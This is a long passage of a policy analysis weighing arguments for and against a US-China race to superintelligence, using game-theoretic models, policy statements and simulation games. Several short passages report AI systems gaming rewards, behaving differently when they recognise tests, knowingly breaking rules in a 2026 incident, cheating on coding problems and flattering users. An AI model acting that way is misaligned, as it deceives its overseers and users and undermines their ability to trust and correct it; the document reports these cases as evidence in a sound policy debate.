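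Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting the United States to win is political. Past dictatorships ended because people rebelled or soldiers mutinied, he argues, and robotic police and soldiers would do neither. He admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, but thinks the history of such governments makes it reckless to let them win.

He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a cheater who built more gained little. By contrast, a government that secretly restarted its AI programme might gain everything within months. Both sides would know this, so the agreement would collapse.

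This amounts to changing two numbers in the trust game. If being left behind is worth −97 to a state instead of 1, the state should hold back only if it is at least 99 percent sure that its rival will too. If racing alone is also worth 5 instead of 3, more than the 4 from mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and trust no longer helps.

### The argument in American policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the American effort to build the atomic bomb, to get to AGI first. This was the first recommendation in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. Under the plan, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the materials they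 need a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence supply system.

The Commission also describes China's pursuit of "multipolarization" as an attempt to weaken and constrain the United States and its democratic allies, while China, Russia, Iran and North Korea threaten their neighbours freely. This view of a multipolar world gives the Commission another reason to want American dominance in AI.

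The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare". Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China's progress might surprise it at any time, and shouldn't count on intelligence agencies for a warning. This is the realist point about uncertainty. It is a sensible reason to prepare, but it has a weakness as a reason to race, because no evidence that China was behind or uninterested could count against it. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

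The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. According to the plan's introduction, quoted in The Hill, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits.

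That is a much smaller prize than Aschenbrenner's, because a country can lose market share and win it back. The introduction also compares the contest to the space race. The Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after losing the race to the Moon in 1969, so the comparison supports trying hard to win but doesn't imply that the loser would stop being a major power.

By autumn 2026, American officials were speaking of much higher stakes. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the AI industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation,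 blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and said that winning would help to address the risks. A few days earlier, Bessent had said that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. In June he had called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Bessent has also helped negotiate with China about AI, which the administration now calls "superintelligence" regardless of its abilities. In November 2026 he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that an American lead was still the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). So supporters of racing can accept limited agreements,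 provided these don't slow the United States down.

Bessent said in June that China is willing to discuss AI because the United States is ahead, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, whose headline accused him of talking wildly (观察者网, *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*, 2026). The same article quotes China's foreign ministry saying that two major AI powers should work together on developing and governing the technology. China might want such talks even if it were level with the United States, so the talks are weak evidence for Bessent's explanation.

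### Whether a lead buys safety

Supporters of racing need not think that AI is safe. Aschenbrenner worries about losing control of superintelligence and sees this as one more reason to be well ahead. Making such a system safe might require a six-month pause at a critical moment, or a large share of the available computing power. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

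Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He compares this to the bargain in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up the bomb.

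The American lead looks too short for this plan. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Chinese models were six months behind, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a Chinese company matches a new American model in six to 18 months, according to PolitiFact. A six-month pause would use up the whole lead on the first estimate and at least a third of it on the second. The lead in chips may be longer. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in that area.

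Even a long lead helps only if the leader uses some of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration wants dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. Trump's answer to Amodei in September supports them. The heads of leading American AI companies had asked to use some of the country's lead for safety, and Trump cited that lead as his reason to refuse. Aschenbrenner could reply that the time to pause comes later, during the intelligence explosion, and that a lead of a few months is too small to give up. But if Mearsheimer is right that great powers never have enough power, no leader will ever think its lead is large enough to use some of it for safety.

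Trump's reply is that winning comes first and makes the risks easier to deal with. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that Bessent told Axios that AI labs must own their risks. Neither reply explains what would make a government slow down once it had won.

The trade-off between safety and speed may be smaller than either side thinks. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that worrying about safety would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If so, a country with a narrow lead could do safety work and keep its lead, and the race would not justify skipping that work. Aschenbrenner is considering much larger effects, such as months of delay. Nobody has yet had to make a superintelligent system safe, so we don't know how much delay it would cause.

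If the United States held a long lead, China would also, by Aschenbrenner's own account, be watching a rival approach the power to disarm it. He concedes in a note that states would have a big incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues think he assumes too easily that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. They acknowledge that China might not attack, because its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

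Aschenbrenner's offer of a deal is partly meant to prevent such a desperate attack, but it conflicts with his argument against treaties. If states cannot trust each other's promises to hold back, China has little reason to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could overthrow its government at will. He might answer that China would have no choice by then, but China's leaders could foresee that and would have a reason to act earlier.

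Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner recognises that anyone would find such power hard to resist, but hopes the constitutional system designed by America's founders would hold.

### Racing to end the uncertainty

Sarah Kreps, an American political scientist, makes a different argument for speed that doesn't require either side to win. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, she argues that the period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one. Governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. They can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters. The longer this lasts,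 the more chances they have to misjudge each other. Reaching AGI sooner, with each side able to follow the other's progress, could therefore be safer than a long wait.

She also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage. A government could use it to simulate the economic damage from sanctions, the effects of a blockade on politics at home, or the chance that a proxy war would spread. If rival governments kept their own systems but agreed on common starting assumptions and formats for the results, their forecasts might converge even while their aims differed. She grants that leaders might trust a flawed simulation too much, and proposes that armed forces test these systems early and agree on what to do when they fail.

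Her argument for speed depends on how far away AGI is. She assumes 15 to 30 years, in which case faster progress could remove a decade or more of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, going faster would barely shorten the wait and would mostly reduce the time for testing.

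The harder problem is that Kreps assumes governments and companies would be open enough about their test results and computing power for others to follow their progress. She admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make governments more secretive. If they are right, moving as fast as Kreps wants would reduce the openness she relies on for safety.

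She replies that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake, and that openness can grow in small steps that each side can check. Outsiders can track computing power, audit hardware and measure electricity use without intrusive inspections. They can also examine open-weight models, which the Action Plan supports. These methods would show the size of a rival's effort fairly well but much less about its algorithms, where a secret improvement could be worth as much as many new data centres.

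Her historical example also fits her argument poorly. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But those crises came after the United States had built the atomic bomb, so the new weapon's arrival had not ended the uncertainty. AGI's arrival might not end it either, particularly if each side then started to worry about superintelligence.

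### What the case assumes

The most basic factual assumption is that China is racing or soon will be. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if the US government thought it was racing for survival.

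The case also assumes that a country can keep its lead. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their most important algorithms. If that remains true, American companies that race ahead are also speeding up China's programme. He expected the government to respond by protecting the technology much more tightly. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that looser export controls and commercial deals have gone against that expectation. He also finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts were more convincing about computing and energy than about politics.

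Two further assumptions make restraint look foolish. One is that being first brings an advantage large and lasting enough to make second place intolerable. The other is that a government could break an agreement and pull ahead before anyone noticed.

Finally, the winner must be able to control what it builds. In the trust game where the state left behind gets −97 and each side gets 2 if both race, a government needed to be 99 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If a race would instead end in a system that neither could control, and that outcome is also worth −97 to each side, holding back is the better choice whenever there is any chance that the rival will do the same.

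## The case that racing harms the racer

Losing control of superintelligence is one of several ways in which a state could win the race and regret it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it, even when it is ahead.

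### What a decisive advantage implies

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only under two conditions. It would have to arrive in a sudden leap, because other states could match slow progress or interfere with it. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because no state can dominate another that can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

If China's leaders believed all this, they would have a strong motive for a preventive attack, which is also a risk of Aschenbrenner's plan. They might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited.

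The United States could escape this danger in three ways, but each weakens the case for racing. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no rival to beat. The project might stay secret, but China could watch construction, electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is close and the United States has no lead that would give it time for safety work.

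Spying is another problem, since even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The American project helps China keep up if China can steal the results, and gives China more reason to attack if it can't. Tight security would also concentrate the work in fewer places, making an attack easier.

This argument's weak point is that China has to recognise the project in time. American companies already build very large data centres for commercial reasons, and a sudden leap in AI capability could happen inside one of them without any change visible to satellites. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to detect.

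Katzke and Futerman's argument about losing control doesn't depend on what China can see. A system that could overpower any army could also overpower the army of the country that built it. The sudden leap in capability that makes it decisive would leave very little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might fail. They claim only that the risk of losing control is higher in a world where racing makes sense than in one where it doesn't, and take no position on how likely it is.

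They also worry that racing could lead to dictatorship at home. The few people in charge of the AI system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Part of the remedy might be a system that refuses unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Designing one would take time and public debate, which a fast, secret project would not allow.

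Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would rather hold back together than race, which makes their choice a trust game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, so a state needs very little trust in its rival to choose it.

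Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, as Katzke and Futerman admit. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. Calling the situation a trust game therefore doesn't tell us whether restraint takes 11 percent confidence or 90 percent.

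### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues also see three dangers in racing, but their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being decisive. The simplest danger is that a country can lose, since at most one can come first, and it may not be the United States. If American talk of a race provokes an all-out Chinese effort that would not otherwise have happened, that talk will have made an American defeat more likely.

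A race could also cause a war that neither side planned. Faster development of military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker state might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Uncertainty about who was stronger would add to the danger. If one side had secretly broken into the other's military networks, both could go to war expecting to win.

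The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of such a strike could still make a government quick to shoot. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller likewise argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

The danger of losing control of AI starts with how companies train it. Developers reward a system for behaviour they want, but the reward only roughly matches what they intend, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers also can't easily tell why a system behaves well, and the most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently during it. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a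 platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards.

We can't infer from these incidents how likely superintelligence is to escape control. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But people who build AI may be no better than others at predicting what it will do. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems threaten human survival or that they don't.

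Racing makes this danger worse by taking time, money and people away from safety research. It also makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. With many competitors, the least careful one may decide the outcome for everybody. Rendall and colleagues cite a count of 72 programmes in 37 countries working on AGI in 2020, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could afford to train a leading model today, so the present problem is smaller than this count suggests.

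Unlike defeat in war, a loss of control of AI harms the winner too, so each state has a reason to care about its rival's safety measures. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states should share solutions for controlling AI for the same reason. A state can do this without a treaty and benefits even if its rival gives nothing in return.

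### Cutting corners

Governments haven't yet raced to superintelligence, so the best evidence on whether racing weakens safety comes from companies. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. These policies show that the companies expected competition to lower their standards.

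Brundage also compares how long companies tested their models before release. They had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 their reports typically described external testing that lasted days or weeks. Better procedures could explain some of the change, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would have fixed more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and users reported that coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated on programming problems. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because far more people were using these products than before and would have found more faults anyway.

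Security was also poor. RAND researchers found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers, although the companies expected to build extremely powerful systems within months or years.

Brundage expects the same pressure to affect armed forces, since cautious ones will be at a disadvantage if their rivals automate first. One possible result is a "flash war", which he compares to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would respond to each other so quickly that they did serious harm before any human understood what was happening, and before leaders could use the hotline to prevent escalation.

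All this is indirect evidence about states. A government might test more carefully than a start-up because it doesn't need to please investors, or it might test less because secrecy hides its mistakes. But the rules governments impose on companies already influence how much those companies cut corners.

### Giving up rules for security

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the argument that a country must drop its AI safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the US said the country needed it to avoid losing to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He thinks it could do so only if extra speed produced a lasting lead, rules slowed companies down,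 and the gain in speed were worth more to national security than the protection the rules gave.

As evidence that a lead would not last, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A country that had given up its safeguards for that lead would have lost most of the lead in about a year. The figure is less conclusive than it looks, because test scores bunch together as models get close to full marks, and a 2 percent gap could still take many months to close. But even if China is six to 18 months behind, as the estimates suggest, the United States would soon lose its lead if it stopped advancing.

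Abiri's evidence that rules don't slow companies down is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, which seems to have had only small effects on competitiveness. But rules for cars and factories may be a poor guide to rules for AI, where a delay of a few months could change who is ahead.

He then considers how deregulation would affect security over time. In the near term, the main threats are cyberattacks and disinformation produced by machines on a huge scale. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons. Eventually, states might deploy AGI that they can't control. Because AI spreads quickly, a country that drops its safeguards makes dangerous abilities available to its enemies as well as its own companies. Other governments then feel pressure to drop theirs, which is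 the mutual deregulation his title refers to.

This is a good argument against weakening safety rules in the hope of a permanent lead in ordinary AI. It is weaker if Aschenbrenner is right about an intelligence explosion, because then even a short lead could be decisive.

### A model of racing and pausing

Game theorists have tried to work out how bad a loss of control would have to be for a selfish state to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. A state that pauses gives up speed in exchange for complete safety. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both states.

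Four other quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 both states benefit equally from safe superintelligence.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Catastrophe is worth −*C*.
- Technical uncertainty determines how reliably greater capability and speed lead to victory. When it is high, the slower state has a better chance of winning.

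Different values of these quantities lead to four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call "worlds".

| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both see catastrophe as so costly that racing isn't worth it |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to pause, but only if the other does |
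| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can win safely, while the laggard needs speed to have a chance |

A simplified example shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose the two states are equally capable, *W* is 1, and a state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time. If both race or neither does, each wins half the time. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0.

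If the rival pauses, a state compares these two payoffs:

- Pausing gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Racing gives 0.9 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × *C*) = 0.765 − 0.135*C*.

The two are equal when 0.135*C* = 0.265, so *C* is about 2. Above that, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses.

If the rival races, the payoffs are different:

- Pausing gives 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.15 × *C* = 0.1 − 0.135*C*.
- Racing gives 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15 × *C* = 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

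These are equal when 0.015*C* = 0.325, so *C* is about 22. This second threshold is much higher because the rival's racing already creates most of the danger. Pausing reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 percent, and it lowers the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 10 percent.

| Payoff to a state | *C* = 1 | *C* = 10 | *C* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
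| It races alone | 0.63 | −0.59 | −3.29 |
| It pauses alone | −0.04 | −1.25 | −3.95 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −1.08 | −4.08 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Pausing is always best |

As *C* rises from 2 to 22, the trust a state needs in order to pause falls quickly. At *C* = 3, it should pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will pause too. At *C* = 10, it needs to be only 14 percent sure.

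A *C* of 3 means that the gap in value between losing the race and losing control of AI is three times the gap between winning the race and losing it. Someone who thinks a loss of control could kill everybody, but that people could live under a foreign power's dominance, might well choose a number above 3. A government that considers losing control and losing the race equally bad has a *C* of 0 and will race whatever its rival does.

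### How far the model can be trusted

Nobody can measure *C*, and the 15 percent risk is also a guess. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5 percent. Small changes to such guesses change the thresholds a lot. Each row of the table repeats the illustration with one assumption changed.

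| Assumption changed | *C* above which a state pauses if its rival does | *C* above which it pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 22 |
| Racing carries a 5 percent risk | 7.9 | 75 |
| Pausing still leaves a 5 percent risk | 3.2 | 33 |
| *W* is 0.7, so the loser gets some benefit | 1.1 | 15 |
| A lone racer wins 82 percent of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A lone racer wins 68 percent of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |

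The last two rows use levels of technical uncertainty from Roussel and colleagues' charts. If racing improves a state's chances only modestly, pausing becomes attractive even when catastrophe is not much worse than losing. Much of the disagreement about racing may therefore be about how much speed a state gains by neglecting safety. The third row matters too, because it's optimistic to assume that a pause removes all the danger.

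The model also treats a moratorium as a slower and safer route to superintelligence, so one of the two states always wins the race, even when both pause. This makes it of little use for assessing a permanent ban, under which neither state would get superintelligence.

When the states are unequal, the laggard can choose to race even if the leader is willing to hold back. At the lower level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues chart, a laggard with a 12 percent chance of winning when both states do the same thing raises that chance to 38 percent by racing alone. With *W* at 1 and *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is still more likely to win, but the world faces about a 6 percent risk of catastrophe. A responsible American government could be in this position if China were well behind and did not consider a loss of control much worse than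 an American victory.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a good deal. Its states choose only once, while real governments can change course, and the loser of a real race might go on to build its own superintelligence. Elected leaders may also lose the next election over a pause that would help the country in 20 years, so a government may not choose the policy that serves the national interest in the model. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium exist today as a separate question.

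### Two models from RAND

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simpler model. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and exactly one gets AGI first. Coming first is worth *A*, coming second is worth *B*, and acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, where *x* is below one half.

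By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and in a trust game if it is less. With *A* − *B* at 1 and *x* at 0.1, as in the earlier illustration, the boundary is *c* = 0.4. A 15 percent risk corresponds to this value of *c* when the catastrophe is worth about −2.7, so the prisoner's dilemma ends at roughly the same point in both models.

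The two papers disagree about whether a state should hold back when its rival is already racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that the rival's acceleration is enough to do the full harm to both countries, so holding back alone never makes sense, however great the danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that a careful state can still prevent catastrophe by winning. That assumption is most plausible if only the first superintelligent system matters. If a reckless loser can still cause disaster with its own system, Abraham and colleagues are closer to the truth and unilateral restraint achieves less.

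Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, so that fear of retaliation can support restraint. Restraint can last if AGI seems far away and a normal programme brings greater benefits in the meantime. But the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to retaliate, so restraint would be hardest to maintain when it mattered most.

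*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) has a bleaker basic game, in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the stable outcome is that they sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play can encourage restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but discourages it in Root's, so repeated interaction alone is not enough to make states cooperate. Root finds a possible way out only after adding risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These could give the two countries a reason to cooperate against proliferation.

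Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If only one fears losing control, it will want to pause but will have good reason to expect the other won't.

### What people do in a simulated race

Unlike the states in these models, players in a simulation can misjudge each other, bluff and lose their nerve. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of "Intelligence Rising" played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the others had chosen. A facilitator then decided what happened. When a team built the most powerful kind of AI in the game, the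 players usually had to roll dice to see if it was safe.

Teams often reached that kind of AI at the same time, on the last turn, so there was no single winner. Companies told governments how much they cared about safety but often neglected it internally. Spying was almost universal. In one game, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty against certain research but continued it in secret. Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

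Governments often tried to negotiate near the end of the game, but agreements made under time pressure usually failed, and some collapsed into fighting in the last minutes. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and agreed on a treaty with strict checks, though even then the outcome usually depended on chance.

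The facilitators changed their minds as well, becoming much more worried about a war caused by AI competition and more willing to accept a Chinese "victory" if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Such an agreement would resemble the promise of non-interference that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make to China, except that both sides would make it before anyone had won.

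These games are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games. The game's design made companies race ahead unless governments stepped in, so it is no surprise that companies usually outran governments. Many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so, and they may have acted out the disasters they already expected. When Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence that a losing state would attack, they are partly citing the expectations of people who share their concerns.

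The players' behaviour is more informative where the rules left them free to choose. People who knew a good deal about AI risk still lied about their research and put off negotiating until it was too late, so understanding the danger was not enough to make them cooperate.

### Whether governments see the danger

In all these arguments, a government acts on the risk it perceives, which may differ from the true risk. A leader who thinks a loss of control is science fiction will race even if the true *C* is 100. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely.

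Those who argue that racing harms the racer begin by citing expert warnings. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It attracted more than 30,000 signatures. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025, the Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

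Polls suggest that the public is also worried. In 2023, 43 percent of respondents in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought that AI posed risks to humanity. In a later poll, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was safe and controllable. These results show widespread concern, but the questions differed, so the results can't show whether concern is growing.

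Governments responded at first. In late 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. By May 2024, 11 countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

The American government then changed direction. In January 2025, as Abiri recounts, President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. The next month, Vice President Vance warned a Paris summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 suggests that he still thinks the danger is low, or that he fears losing the race more. Experts and the public may be more worried than they were, but the model depends on what leaders believe.

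The strongest recent evidence of rising concern comes from people who build AI systems. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were asking for limits on their own industry, though they are probably more worried than their colleagues.

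Amodei's views have also changed. In October 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman quote as an example of the thinking behind a race. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. An established company may also benefit from rules that newcomers would struggle to meet.

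Amodei's plan falls between racing and pausing. Roussel and colleagues suspect that if their model included a middle option, in which a state keeps developing AI but spends more on safety, that option would be the best one under some narrow conditions. The length of the lead is probably one of them. If China is six months behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of the American lead, and a second wait could use up the rest unless China slowed down too.

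## The case that there is no AI arms race

Some writers accept that the United States and China compete over AI but deny that the competition is an arms race. They think that most people who argue for or against racing wrongly assume that a race is under way or soon will be. Some of them add that the companies and officials who call the competition an arms race have something to gain from doing so, and that such talk could start one.

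### Scharre's test

The best-known sceptic is Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. Countries may well be racing to adopt it, but he expects the more important advantages to come from civilian uses, because higher productivity compounds over time.

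Scharre's example is the Industrial Revolution. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. The conquests followed industrialization, which suggests that a government lagging in AI should worry about its industries at least as much as its weapons.

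Scharre tests whether there is an arms race against a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979. The United States and China arguably meet most of it, since they are rivals of roughly comparable strength whose defence policies depend on each other. But their competition does not meet the definition's requirement for pace. Wallace thought that military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 percent, and sometimes 20 to 25 percent, in an arms race. Analysts at Bloomberg found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 percent of the total.

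Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that this was "clearly not an arms race". He put AI at about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and said that the department's real priority was a fighter jet. He also argued that a lead in models is little help to an army that can't use them. If Chinese labs are six to 12 months behind American ones, but the American armed forces are five or ten years behind the labs, the country that adopts AI better will gain more than the country that invents it first. This weakens the case that a short lead in models would decide a war, unless the models become good enough to handle most of the adoption themselves.

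Scharre's test is weak because it measures money. Battleships and nuclear missiles were expensive, so an arms race in either was bound to show up in the budget. But software is cheap to copy, and private companies have already paid to develop most of it. An army could change how it fights while spending 1 percent of its budget on AI. Scharre acknowledges that AI spending is hard to count, and the Pentagon has no good figure for it.

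He still thinks the competition is dangerous. He calls it a security dilemma and shares Brundage's worry that automated forces could end up fighting too fast for people to control, with neither side gaining an advantage. He compares this to the First World War, when Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. The weapons made soldiers on both sides suffer more and gave neither side much advantage.

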